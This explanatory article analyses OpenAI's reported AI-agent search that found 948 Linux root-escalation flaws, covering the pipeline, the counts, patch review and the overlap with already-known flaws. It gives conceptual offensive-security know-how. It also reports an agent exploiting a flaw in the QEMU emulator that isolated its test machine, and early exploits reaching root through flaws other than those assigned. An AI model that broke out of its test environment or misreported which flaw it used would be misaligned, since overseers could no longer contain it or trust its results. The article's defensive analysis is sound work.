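# OpenAI's AI search of the Linux kernel and the 948 privilege-escalation flaws it reported

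## What OpenAI announced and the terms needed to follow it

On 4 November 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published *A thousand fewer paths to root*, a report on an automated search by AI agents for security flaws in the Linux operating system. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a test machine. OpenAI linked its agents into a pipeline, in which each stage passes its results to the next. One run of the pipeline found 948 distinct flaws that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. The agents also wrote a proposed repair for each flaw. OpenAI put the cost of the run at $1.2 million.

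The cost is an API cost, meaning the price OpenAI would charge outside developers for the same model usage. OpenAI's own spending on chips and electricity is a different figure. The flaws are called "distinct" because the agents sometimes wrote several working attacks on the same underlying fault, and those attacks count as one flaw.

The run took place in October, according to Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, a short item on the Czech site Root.cz. It lasted 30 hours, according to Amprazis (2026) in *Η AI εντόπισε 948 ευπάθειες στο Linux μέσα σε μόλις 30 ώρες*.

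### The kernel, root and the attacker who is already inside

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and what each program may do. A text editor, for instance, cannot read the disk by itself. It sends a request to the kernel, which checks whether the account running the editor may open the file, then returns either the contents or an error. Programs also have to go through the kernel to get memory or a network connection.

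Strictly speaking, Linux is the name of the kernel alone. People install a distribution, such as Ubuntu or Debian, which packages the kernel with thousands of other programs. Linux kernels run most web servers and most of the machines that cloud companies rent out, as well as Android phones, home routers and the world's fastest supercomputers. One fault in the shared source code can affect very different devices, though rarely all of them, since a phone maker leaves out the parts that only a data centre needs. The kernel has around 40 million lines of code, going by the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026). In it, gagarin0, a contributor at the Russian site LINUX.ORG.RU, reports that the agents concentrated on about 2.8 million lines, some 7% of the total.

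Root is the Linux account with full control of the machine. Whoever holds it can read and change any file, install or remove any program, create accounts, and erase the logs that would show what happened. People and programs normally work under ordinary accounts with much narrower rights, so that a mistake or a break-in under one account stays there. A flaw in the kernel is serious because the kernel enforces this separation, and the flaw can undo it.

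Local privilege escalation, or LPE, means gaining root when one can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. All 948 flaws are of this kind. Because the attacker needs that access first, nobody can use an LPE flaw by itself to break into a stranger's computer over the internet.

Getting in as an ordinary user is often the easy part. Suppose a hosting company keeps the websites of two hundred small businesses on one Linux server, each under its own account. One of them, a florist, has not updated its shop software for years, and an attacker uses a known hole in it to run programs on the server. The attacker can read the florist's orders and deface its pages, but the kernel blocks every attempt to open the other 199 customers' files. With a working LPE, the attacker becomes root and gains access to all two hundred sites, their customer databases and the hosting company's own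 logs. The attacker could also have started by renting an account on the server for a few dollars a month.

How much an LPE flaw matters thus depends on who shares the machine. The security company Bugcrowd made the same distinction in its advice on Copy Fail, an earlier Linux flaw that gave root to any logged-in user (an AI system from the firm Theori had found it in about an hour). Bugcrowd rated the risk highest where many parties run code on one kernel: clusters shared by several customers, servers that automatically build and test software, and the sandboxes in which AI products execute code. Where each customer has a separate virtual machine with its own kernel, Bugcrowd advised treating the flaw at standard priority, because an attacker who gains root there controls only their own virtual machine. A laptop with a single user falls in between. The ordinary account can already access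 most of what a thief would want, but root makes an intruder much harder to detect and remove.

### Flaws, exploits and two kinds of patch

Much of the press coverage ran together four things that the Linux work produced, or might yet produce.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can use to break a security rule. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, such as one that makes a program draw a window in the wrong place. People and AI models both make mistakes when telling the two apart by reading code, so OpenAI's agents treated each suspected vulnerability as a candidate and then tried to trigger it in an isolated test machine. They triggered 1,724 candidates, according to figures gagarin0 took from OpenAI's report.

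An exploit is a program that uses a vulnerability to do something forbidden, in this case to turn an ordinary account into root. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can take a lot of work. Linux has several built-in defences meant to make unrepaired kernel flaws hard to use, and many flaws that crash a machine never give an attacker anything more than the crash. A working exploit is therefore proof that a flaw is dangerous and not just untidy, which developers otherwise argue about at length. The lack of an exploit is much weaker evidence that a flaw is harmless, because the agents may have given up on one that a more patient attacker could use.

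The figure 948 counts flaws with at least one working exploit. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) and the EconoTimes headline *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) both give it as the number of exploits. The number of exploits was higher, 1,169 by gagarin0's account. The error is fairly harmless, since the number of flaws is what matters to anyone who has to repair them.

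The agents wrote a candidate patch for each of the 948 flaws. A candidate patch is a proposed code change that has not been accepted into Linux. It can be wrong in ways that a test does not show. It may block the known exploit but leave the flaw open to a different one, or it may fix the flaw but slow down or break something that other software relies on. Before a patch becomes part of Linux, a maintainer, the developer responsible for that part of the kernel, has to review and accept it. The patch then enters mainline, the official version of the source. Distributions take their own versions from mainline, and the exploit keeps working on each machine until its owner installs the update.

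Fadilpašić (2026) uses "found and patched" in the headline *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. Leong opens with "found and fixed" but two paragraphs later mentions candidate patches for human review, which is a different claim. OpenAI's own title adds to the confusion, because there are a thousand fewer paths to root only on machines that have received a thousand repairs, and on 4 November no machine had. The summary beneath the title is more careful. OpenAI wrote that the pipeline "validated and generated patches for" the flaws, which is accurate as long as "generated" is not taken to mean "applied".

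Of the early accounts, gagarin0's states most plainly that Linux had not accepted 948 fixes. When OpenAI finished its study, mainline contained fixes for 61 of the flaws, some of them from other people who had found the same problems. Fikar likewise says that the maintainers still have to review the patches and decide which to take. Kovacs's (2026) headline, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, avoids the problem by mentioning only the exploits.

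### Which model did the work

In its summary of 4 November, OpenAI referred to "our cyber model" without naming it. The first reporters described the model differently. Kovacs and gagarin0 called it only an unreleased OpenAI model for cybersecurity. *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), from OpenNET, a Russian news site for open-source software, attributes the code analysis and the exploits to two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Fikar names only GPT-5.6 Cyber.

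OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, a day after the Linux report. The launch page, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes it as a model for finding exploitable vulnerabilities and developing fixes, trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI calls it a variant of GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's general-purpose models. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first.

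Coverage of the launch credits GPT-6 Cyber with the Linux result. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), which draws on a story by the news outlet Axios, is the clearest. It reports OpenAI's statement that the model "helped an automated system" identify the 1,724 flaws and exploit 948 of them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber, New AI Model Designed To Detect Software Vulnerabilities* and Stegmüller's *GPT-6 Cyber* also link the 948 flaws to the model. Both mention flaws in the Firefox browser as well, 81 of them by the Free Press Journal's count, which are not included in the kernel figures.

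The unreleased cyber model mentioned on the 4th was very probably GPT-6 Cyber, since OpenAI released a cyber model on the 5th. The timing of the run also fits, because Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, had reported the coming model by name on 24 September, before the October run began.

The two reports that name GPT-5.6 Cyber are harder to explain away entirely, because they appeared on different sites and OpenNET links directly to OpenAI's publication. Fikar's brief item appears to contain at least one slip, since it gives 219 information leaks (flaws that reveal kernel memory without by themselves giving control), while OpenNET and gagarin0 both give 291. The confusion probably comes from an earlier run, though this is a guess. In July OpenAI had tried a similar system on the kernel with a model named GPT-5.6 Sol, and its November report compares the two runs, so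 a hurried reader could easily have attached the older version number to the newer model. OpenNET may also be partly right, if an older model handled some stage of the October pipeline. The word "helped" in Slashdot's introduction is consistent with that, but OpenAI's own phrase, "one run with our cyber model", suggests a single model.

The July system found and exploited 166 distinct LPE flaws, and the October system 948. The October model, GPT-6 Cyber, was from a newer generation than the July model and was also specially trained for security work, so one cannot tell from the two totals how much each change contributed. Had OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Cyber in October, both models would have belonged to the same generation, and the security training would be the obvious explanation for the increase.

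## How the agents searched, tested and patched the kernel

OpenAI ran the pipeline on the current kernel source in mid-October 2026, using different agents for each stage. Scout agents chose which code to read, and analyst agents read it and listed possible flaws. Validation agents tried to trigger each flaw in a test machine, exploit agents tried to use the triggered flaws to gain root access, and patch agents drafted repairs. Human researchers then reviewed the results. *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what each stage produced and how long it took.

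The pipeline begins with quick guesses about a lot of code because a model can read a few hundred lines quickly, though it is often wrong about them. A working exploit is very strong evidence that a flaw is real, but it takes far longer to build, so the pipeline saves that work for guesses that pass earlier checks.

OpenAI had used a similar order a year earlier in Aardvark, a security agent built on GPT-5. Aardvark began by analysing a project's entire code to work out what an attacker might target, according to OpenAI's page on the agent. It then tried to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated environment and used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to write a patch for a person to review (The Hacker News, 2025). By the time of that report, Aardvark had helped find at least ten open-source flaws that received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For the kernel, which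 is much larger than most projects, OpenAI had scouts narrow the search first. It also split Aardvark's single test into two, one to show that a fault exists and one to show that it gives root access.

### Choosing which code to read

The scouts picked out 5,034 pieces of the kernel source, which Leong describes as high-value targets for an audit. The run concentrated on these pieces, which total 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. They averaged about 560 lines each, short enough for an agent to study closely.

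The aim at this stage is to avoid wasted effort. Much of the kernel consists of drivers, which operate particular devices, and any one computer uses only a few of them. Ordinary users' programs cannot influence what some of the other code does, so a fault there is unlikely to help anyone gain root. Reading the whole kernel with the same care would have given the analysts about fourteen times as much work, and they would probably have found far fewer such faults per line.

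The scouts looked for the code most likely to contain flaws instead of choosing at random. If they chose well, the rest of the kernel has fewer flaws per line. The total for the whole kernel therefore can't be estimated by dividing 948 by 7%, which gives around 13,500. Analysts could estimate how many fewer flaws the rest contains per line by searching a random sample of the code that the scouts passed over.

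A scout's mistake is also harder to correct than any other agent's. Several later checks can catch an analyst's false alarm, but if a scout skips code that contains a serious flaw, no later agent in the run looks there and the flaw doesn't appear in the results.

### Reading the code and listing suspects

The analysts produced 2,308 candidates from the 5,034 pieces in 12 hours. That is about one every 19 seconds, which is only possible with many agents working at once. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need 7,000 hours, or close to four working years, to read the same code, and few people can read kernel code carefully at that speed all day.

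Software developers could already search for faults automatically by fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of partly random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing doesn't require understanding the code, and any crash it reports really happened. But it can miss a fault that appears only after a particular series of steps, because random inputs may never produce that series. A model that reads the code can reason about which steps would trigger the fault. OpenAI said Aardvark did not rely on fuzzing, and compared its approach to that of a human researcher who reads code, then writes and runs tests.

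An agent reading code can mistake a harmless line for a dangerous one because it has not seen, or has misunderstood, code in another file that makes the line safe. Models are also good at writing convincing explanations of faults that do not exist, and a longer explanation is no more likely to be true. If OpenAI had stopped at this stage, it would have had 2,308 plausible descriptions and no reliable way to tell which were worth a maintainer's time.

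### Triggering each suspected flaw

For each candidate, a validation agent wrote a small program meant to trigger the suspected fault, then ran it in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. If the kernel crashes, the damage stays inside the virtual machine, and the agent can start a fresh copy and try again.

These machines also had tools that detect memory errors. On a normal computer, a kernel can write to the wrong place in its memory and keep running for hours with no visible problem. The tools record the error when it occurs, so an agent does not have to wait for a crash or guess its cause. The stage ended with 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities, about 75% of the candidates.

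Even a well-written description of a nonexistent fault cannot pass this test. The test is valuable mainly because it does not depend on a model's opinion. OpenAI could have asked a second model to check the first one's work, which does remove some errors, but two models with similar training may well misread the same line in the same way.

OpenAI had used judging agents elsewhere, in Patch the Planet, a programme it started in June 2026 to find and repair flaws in open-source software. One of the programme's systems searched for variants of known vulnerabilities, and specialised agents judged the findings, according to OpenAI's page on the programme. The system then removed duplicates and likely false alarms and passed the best-supported cases to security engineers, who confirmed them by hand. Manual confirmation works for a moderate number of findings, but with the 2,308 candidates in the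 Linux run it would have taken up most of the project. Test machines did the confirmation there instead.

AI code review, the routine checking of new code for mistakes, provides some evidence that running code reduces false alarms. Earlier AI reviewers usually saw only the lines that a programmer had changed. OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could also read the rest of the project and run code. The reviewer gained both abilities at once, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from running code. The result is still consistent with the Linux run, and both abilities help keep an agent from drawing conclusions from too little information.

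The validation stage was meant to weed out false candidates, as OpenNET says, but some of the 584 that dropped out may have been real. According to Antipov, the agents lacked the time or the right conditions to confirm them. For example, a fault in the driver for an unusual device may be impossible to trigger on a simulated computer that doesn't have the device. So at least three-quarters of the analysts' candidates were real faults.

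### From a fault to root access

Many kernel faults are of no use to an attacker, so the exploit agents tried to turn the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities into programs that gained root access from an ordinary account. After OpenAI merged the root exploits that relied on the same fault, 948 distinct flaws remained. The agents also wrote 291 exploits that only leaked information.

The exploits had to work on a more realistic machine. Gagarin0 describes it as an ordinary desktop distribution with its usual protections switched on, and names four of them:

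- SMEP (Supervisor Mode Execution Prevention) protects against the kernel being tricked into running code from an ordinary program's memory.
- SMAP (Supervisor Mode Access Prevention) stops the kernel from reading or changing an ordinary program's memory except when it means to.
- KASLR (Kernel Address Space Layout Randomization) hides where the kernel sits in memory by choosing a new position at each start.
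- HARDENED_USERCOPY guards the kernel's neighbouring data when the kernel copies something to or from a program, by checking that the copy stays within its proper limits.

With these protections on, an exploit has to get past the same obstacles it would meet on the computers people use. Switching them off would let many more faults lead to root, but the result would be a poor guide to the security of those computers. The run shows that the protections often fail to stop a patient attacker. They may well have stopped some of the exploit agents' other attempts, which is one possible reason why many reproduced vulnerabilities never became root exploits.

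The choice of a desktop system matters too. Desktop distributions enable many features because their makers cannot know what each user will need, and every feature adds code that might contain a usable flaw. A carefully stripped-down server gives an attacker less code to exploit.

OpenAI also tested exploits in the much stricter setting that Google uses for kernelCTF, a competition in which researchers attack a hardened version of Linux that gives ordinary users access to far less of the kernel. OpenNET reports that 21 exploits gained root there and 25 leaked information. Those 21 are under 2% of the 1,169 root exploits the agents had written, which is a strong argument for switching off kernel features that a machine does not need. But the total is close to the 26 root exploits that specialists competing in kernelCTF managed in all of 2026. It may also be low, because if the agents wrote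 their exploits for the desktop system and did not adapt them, some may have failed for reasons that a determined attacker could overcome.

OpenNET reports that one agent also found a flaw in QEMU, the emulator that isolated the test environment, and wrote an exploit for it.

### Checking that the right flaw gave root

It is easy to verify that an exploit has gained root, or full control, but harder to tell which flaw it used. Antipov reports that in one of OpenAI's early runs, 20 of 200 successful exploits gained root through a different vulnerability from the one the agent was supposed to be testing. OpenAI then tightened the checks.

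The agents reached their goal of root access by exploiting real flaws, but not the ones they had been assigned. OpenAI would have listed each assigned flaw as exploitable without evidence, and it might have counted the flaw the agents actually used more than once, under different names. A patch agent would then have repaired the wrong code, and the exploit would still have worked.

One natural check is to repair only the assigned flaw and run the exploit again. If it still gains root, it must be using something else. OpenAI needed tighter checks because, at the early error rate, about 117 of the 1,169 exploits in October would have been credited to the wrong flaw. Whatever OpenAI changed should have greatly reduced that number, though probably not to zero.

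### Techniques the experts had not seen

Researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten exploitation techniques that the experts they consulted did not know, according to gagarin0. OpenAI withheld the details.

A technique is a way of getting from a flaw to root, and an attacker can often reuse it with another flaw. Installing an update removes a flaw that a maintainer has repaired, but removing a technique usually takes a new general protection like SMEP or KASLR, which can take years to design and spread. Publishing ten techniques together would have helped people who already had a flaw but did not know how to use it, so OpenAI had good reason to withhold them. However, this means outsiders cannot judge how original they are. The techniques were new to a group of experts, but spy agencies and companies that sell exploits don't publish what they know, and some of them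 may have been using the same techniques for years.

Both OpenNET and Slashdot report the ten techniques without mentioning that they came from a sample. If the 166 exploits came from the October run, they were about a seventh of the total, and the full set could easily contain more new techniques. But in the July run, the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited exactly 166 distinct flaws. This may be a coincidence, or the experts may have studied the July exploits, which were available months earlier. In that case, the ten techniques came from the older model, and Slashdot is wrong to link them to GPT-6 Cyber.

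### Drafting patches and reviewing them

The patch agents drafted a change to the kernel source for each of the 948 distinct flaws. Along with the analyst's original description, an agent now had a test program that triggered the fault and an exploit that used the fault to gain root access. Both are useful for testing a repair, because a patch that leaves the exploit working has failed.

Such a test is reliable only if the machine behaves the same way each time. Some faults appear only once in many attempts, so if an exploit fails after a patch, the patch may have worked or the agent may just have been unlucky. *The defender's window is closing*, OpenAI's advice on defending software with agents, describes reproducible development environments as the foundation of the process. The Linux run had an advantage because the agents could start identical virtual machines as often as they liked.

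Human researchers checked the cause of each flaw, the exploit and the proposed patch before OpenAI sent anything to the Linux developers, because a patch can pass every test and still be a poor one. Only this review could catch an error that all the agents shared, such as misunderstanding what a piece of code was for.

The sources differ on how far this review had got. OpenNET writes that a person checked every exploit and every patch. Gagarin0, whose account is more specific, reports that OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and patches by the time it published, beginning with the most serious flaws, and was still checking the rest. OpenAI probably intended a person to check each item before sending it, and had not finished by 4 November. That would be unsurprising given the workload. If a researcher needed two hours to understand each flaw, its exploit and its repair, all 948 would take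 nearly 1,900 hours, about a working year for one person.

### Thirty hours or ten days

Amprazis reports that the agents took about 30 hours to find and confirm all 948 flaws. Antipov gives the same figure for the validation stage alone, in which the agents reproduced the 1,724 vulnerabilities. He says the earlier search for candidates took 12 hours and the whole study took ten days.

Antipov's version is more believable because it gives a time for each of the early stages and leaves room for the exploits, which Amprazis's headline figure includes in the same 30 hours. The ten days cover both running the agents and analyzing their output. The first two stages may have taken 30 hours together or 42, depending on whether the validation agents started while the analysts were still reading. They could have, since each candidate can go to a test machine as soon as an analyst has written it down.

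The hours reflect how many agents OpenAI ran at once more than how difficult the work was. With twice as many agents and test machines, the same search might have finished in about half the time for roughly the same API cost. Human review of the patches is harder to speed up, and it was still going on after the ten days ended.

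## What the figure of 948 counts and how many of the flaws were new

The figure of 948 comes last in a series of counts from the October run, and some of the earlier counts include repeats.

| Result | Number | Share of the candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | 100% |
| Reproduced vulnerabilities | 1,724 | 75% |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 | 51% |
| Distinct flaws that give root | 948 | 41% |
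| Demonstrations of information leaks | 291 | 13% |

The agents produced one working root exploit for roughly every two suspected flaws. Slashdot and OpenNET compare the 948 directly with the 1,724, so a reader would naturally conclude that the agents tried to exploit 1,724 flaws and failed with 776.

The 55% success rate that the press figures imply probably understates how well the exploit agents did. In Antipov's account, OpenAI removed repeats only after the agents had written the exploits, so the list of reproduced vulnerabilities they worked from may well have contained repeats too. If each exploit came from a different entry on that list, the agents succeeded with 1,169 of 1,724 entries, or 68%. The 1,724 would then also overstate the number of separate faults, which would be about 1,400 if repeats were as common in the list as among the exploits. If the agents instead wrote several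 exploits for some entries, the list may have had no repeats, and the success rate is 55%.

In either case, hundreds of reproduced faults never led to root. Some leaked information, and others can probably only crash the machine, which is still a nuisance on a server that other people depend on. The 948 patches in gagarin0's account cover only the flaws that gave root. The rest also need fixing, and a better model might later use some of them to get root.

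OpenAI's summary calls the 948 flaws "validated", although the pipeline's validation stage had confirmed 1,724. In the summary, "validated" evidently means that an agent had used the flaw to gain root.

### When two exploits count as one flaw

A search like this can easily find the same flaw more than once. Two analysts can read different parts of the kernel that rely on the same faulty function. Each reports a candidate, both candidates pass the test in the virtual machine, and the exploit agents turn both into root exploits, though one repair to the function would stop both. Merging such duplicates removed 221 of the 1,169 exploits, or 19%.

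The count depends partly on what one chooses to treat as the same fault. If eight drivers share a function that contains a mistake, an attacker can reach it through any of them, but a maintainer can remove it with one change, so it makes sense to count one flaw. If each driver has its own pasted copy of the function, the kernel needs eight repairs, possibly from eight maintainers. Someone who wants to know how much repair work is left would count eight flaws, but someone who studies how programmers go wrong might count only the original mistake.

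OpenAI may have counted one flaw for each separate fix, since gagarin0 reports 948 separate patches for 948 flaws. This is weak evidence, because the numbers would also match if OpenAI had first grouped the exploits into flaws by some other rule and then asked for one patch per flaw.

A more direct check is to apply one patch and see which of the other exploits stop working. If a patch written for one exploit also stops a second, the two probably share a fault. Trying every patch against every exploit would take about 1.1 million runs, but most would be pointless, because a patch to a sound driver is unlikely to affect an exploit for the file system. The result also depends on how the agents write their patches. A patch that switches off a whole feature stops every exploit that needs the feature, including exploits for unrelated faults, which makes the total too low. The total can also be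 too high, because a very narrow patch may block one route to a fault and leave another open.

Exploits that combine two flaws cause a different problem. An attacker may need an information leak to find the kernel's location in memory before a second flaw is useful. If the agents combined flaws in this way, some of the 948 may give root only with the help of another flaw. Fixing that other flaw would stop the exploit but leave the flaw it was written for in the kernel.

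Without any merging, the total would have been 1,169, or 23% higher. A looser merging rule than OpenAI's could have brought it well below 948, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion. The exact rule matters more for comparisons. July's 166 flaws, for instance, are comparable with October's 948 only if OpenAI merged the exploits the same way both times.

### The information leaks

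Antipov also counts 291 leak demonstrations, so Fikar's 219 is almost certainly 291 with the last two digits swapped. Fikar credits the item to Phoronix, a Linux news site, so either Fikar or Phoronix may have made the error.

It is less clear whether 291 is the number of flaws or of demonstration programs. OpenNET writes of 291 vulnerabilities, but gagarin0 and Antipov count demonstrations, and Antipov mentions them before the step that removed repeats. If OpenAI never removed repeats from the 291, and they were as common as among the root exploits, there were about 236 distinct leaks. Adding 291 to 948 for a total of 1,239 exploitable flaws would therefore be a mistake.

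A leak sounds harmless next to full control, but kernel memory can contain passwords and encryption keys that belong to other users.

### What a working exploit proves

OpenNET published its story at 23:35 Moscow time on 5 November. A minute later, an anonymous reader asked how many of the 948 exploits the AI had hallucinated. A second reader replied by quoting the line about 1,169 working exploits, and a third asked who said they all worked.

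A hallucinated exploit would have failed in the test machine, leaving the account that ran it with only ordinary privileges.

A successful exploit shows only that the flaw works on the kind of machine tested, and Antipov cautions that OpenAI tested particular configurations. The reports differ slightly on how many distributions OpenAI used. Gagarin0 describes one ordinary desktop distribution, while OpenNET refers to "typical distributions". If OpenNET is right, the result would be somewhat broader, because a flaw that gives root on several distributions is more likely to work on others.

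OpenAI searched the current kernel source, but many companies run their servers for years on an older kernel, into which the Linux distribution copies selected repairs. Whether those servers have a particular flaw depends partly on its age. They don't have a mistake that was introduced last spring, but nearly all of them have one that is ten years old. Even when a server has the flaw, the exploit may need changes, because kernel exploits often depend on details that differ between versions. It would be useful to know the ages of the 948 flaws, but the published totals don't break them down that way.

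Phones differ more from the test machines. SMEP and SMAP, two of the protections on those machines, are features of Intel and AMD processors, while nearly all phones have ARM processors. An exploit built for the test machines would not run on a phone without changes. The underlying flaw could still be present if it is in code that both kinds of device use, but Android limits the requests an app can make to the kernel much more tightly than a desktop system does. The results therefore do not show that there are 948 ways to take over an Android phone, or that phones are unaffected.

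The test machines were also simulated, and the simulation could have its own faults. OpenNET describes how an agent found the flaw in QEMU, the emulator behind the test environment. The agent's attempts to exploit a suspected kernel flaw kept ending in a crash. It worked out that QEMU, not the kernel, was the cause, and included the QEMU flaw in its report. A less careful agent could have recorded the crash as a kernel vulnerability. Such errors are more likely among the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities than among the 948, since it is easier to cause a crash by accident than to gain root access. The human review of causes and patches should catch most of the rest.

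The totals also don't show how reliably each exploit works. Some kernel exploits succeed nearly every time, and others crash the machine in most attempts. Recovering from a crash takes a few seconds on a virtual machine, but a crash on a company's server may alert an administrator, so an attacker would much rather have a reliable exploit. The difference hardly matters to a maintainer, because the code needs the same repair.

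### The harder test

The 21 root exploits that worked in the hardened kernelCTF setting are 1.8% of the 1,169 total, but that is the success rate only if OpenAI tried them all there. OpenNET gives the number of successes but not the number of attempts. OpenAI may have skipped exploits that obviously could not work, such as those for features the hardened system does not offer. If it tried only the 100 most promising, for example, the success rate would be 21%, and an attacker who chose as carefully could expect about the same rate.

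A higher proportion of the leaks worked on the hardened system, 25 of the 291 demonstrations (8.6%). If OpenAI tried everything, a leak was almost five times as likely as a root exploit to work there. A plausible reason is that a leak only has to read memory, while a root exploit also has to change something and get past the defences against such changes. But the gap could equally come from how OpenAI chose which exploits to try.

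Competitors in kernelCTF demonstrated 26 root exploits in about ten months of 2026, while OpenAI's study took ten days. The two groups of flaws probably overlap little. Developers normally fix a flaw soon after someone demonstrates it in a competition, so most of those shown earlier in the year should have been fixed by the time OpenAI's agents read the source in October. The 26 is a low estimate of what human experts could do in that time, because it counts only the exploits people chose to enter, and specialists who sell exploits privately have good reasons to avoid a public competition.

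The agents had 21 working exploits. For someone who runs a hardened system, that number is more useful than any rate, because an attacker needs only one.

### How many people already knew about

Developers had already fixed 61 of the flaws in mainline. At the end of the study, according to gagarin0, they were preparing fixes for another 43, and people were discussing a further 299 (32% of the total) in public. The summary of Fadilpašić's article gives a similar share: "A third of the flaws were being publicly discussed".

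That summary suggests that a third of the flaws OpenAI found were already known. Gagarin0 presents the same numbers as progress, because the kernel developers had already started on the repairs. OpenAI seems to have meant them that way too, since one heading among its findings is "Maintainers are moving quickly to patch vulnerabilities". The difference matters because the figures include both OpenAI's work and other people's. If OpenAI reported a flaw on a Monday and a maintainer discussed a fix on a public mailing list that Wednesday, the flaw could be among the 299 even though nobody outside OpenAI had known about it the week before.

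Developers had repaired 61 of the flaws by the time the study ended. The agents searched the current source, so these flaws were still in it when the run began. Unless OpenAI's copy was already some weeks old, developers fixed about 6% of the flaws in roughly ten days. They may have acted on OpenAI's reports or already been working on the same problems. Gagarin0's figures do not separate the two.

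OpenAI's July run complicates the count further. Fikar points out that developers kept patching the kernel between the two runs. Some of July's 166 flaws had therefore presumably been fixed by October. Any that OpenAI had reported but nobody had fixed would have turned up again, and could be among the 299 as flaws already public because of OpenAI itself.

### Where 588 comes from

Neither gagarin0 nor Antipov nor OpenNET states how many of the flaws were previously unknown. Subtracting the 61 fixed flaws and the 299 under discussion from 948 gives an estimate of 588, or 62%. This estimate depends on how one counts the 43 flaws whose fixes were in preparation.

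The figure of 588 can be justified in two ways. Linux developers usually prepare fixes on public mailing lists, so the 299 may already include the 43, and subtracting the 43 again would count them twice. Alternatively, the 43 may be new flaws that were being fixed because OpenAI had reported them. But gagarin0 writes of "another" 299, which suggests three separate groups. If they are separate, and all 43 were already known, 545 flaws remain, or 57%. At the other extreme, if the 299 include both the fixed flaws and those with fixes on the way, 649 had not come up in public.

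There was no public sign that anyone else had noticed 588 of the flaws, or about six in ten. OpenAI may have been the first to find more than that, since some of the public discussions of the other flaws could have begun with its reports. It may also have been the first to find fewer, because other people could have known of the flaws and kept quiet. Researchers often report a serious flaw privately until a repair is ready, and criminals and spy agencies have no reason to report the flaws they find.

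Deciding whether a flaw OpenAI reported had already been discussed publicly also takes judgement, as merging the exploits did. Someone may have posted a crash report months earlier without realising that the bug could give an attacker root access, in which case only its seriousness was new. For a maintainer with thousands of old crash reports, learning which ones describe such bugs may be nearly as useful as learning of a new one.

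### Finding the same flaw twice

If about a third of the flaws were already public through other people's work, the overlap also gives a rough idea of how many remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For example, if they mark and release 100 fish, and 10 of the next 50 they catch have marks, then about a fifth of the fish are marked and the lake holds about 500.

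For the kernel, the flaws that other people had made public are the marked fish, and OpenAI's run is the second catch. About a third of the flaws in OpenAI's run were already public, so the public had found about a third of all flaws of this kind. Estimating the total also requires the number of root flaws that other people had made public in the 2.8 million lines the agents searched. If that number were 500, for example, the estimate would be about 1,500 flaws, and about 350 of them would still be unknown to both the public and OpenAI.

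Some flaws are easier to find than others, and both searches are more likely to find those, which increases the overlap. The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, so it probably underestimates the total. Discussions that began with OpenAI's own reports also lower the estimate, because the flaws they discuss get counted as public finds even though OpenAI reported them first. The public had therefore probably found less than a third of the flaws in this code.

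Independent rediscovery was already an important question in 2017, when researchers were debating whether governments should keep flaws secret for use in spying. If different parties often find the same flaws, a government that keeps one secret puts its own citizens at risk, because a rival or a criminal may soon find it too. The case for telling the developers is then much stronger than if rediscovery is rare.

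Two studies from that year reached different answers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 exploits for flaws that a private group had kept secret. It estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 6% of such a collection in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, examined public records of more than 4,000 flaws in web browsers, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. It found that for between 15% and 20% of flaws, someone else reported the same flaw within a year.

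The designs of the two studies explain part of the gap. Ablon and Bogart's flaws came from specialists whose income depended on keeping them secret, and who may have preferred flaws that others were unlikely to find. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular software while many people were searching it and companies were paying for reports. Their method could miss rediscoveries, since people stop reporting a flaw once the developers announce a fix.

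OpenAI's overlap of one third is higher than either result, but it is a total at one moment, not a yearly rate, and other people could have found those flaws at any time before. At RAND's rate, outsiders would take about seven years to find a third of the flaws in a secret collection. Many kernel flaws are more than seven years old, so the overlap alone does not prove that rediscovery has become faster.

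The number of others now searching the same code is better evidence for that. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, recently helped uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. It also describes a graph from Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, showing how many CVE entries developers fix in each new version. The average was about 500 from version 6.9 to 6.19 and has since risen to nearly 2,000, which TechSpot attributes to flaws found by AI. These entries cover many kinds of flaw, most of which probably do not give an attacker root access. OpenNET had also covered a batch of 432 kernel vulnerability reports before OpenAI published its results.

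With that many searches under way, a large overlap is to be expected, and it was probably still growing in November. AI searchers may also overlap more than human ones, because models trained on much the same code and security writing may flag the same lines, while experts with different careers tend to look in different places. If so, a flaw that one company's agents find is more likely than in 2017 to be on someone else's list already or within months.

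Two companies could directly measure how far different models find the same flaws by running their agents separately on the same version of the kernel and having a trusted third party compare the lists before either company reported anything. This would also remove the doubt about who started which discussion.

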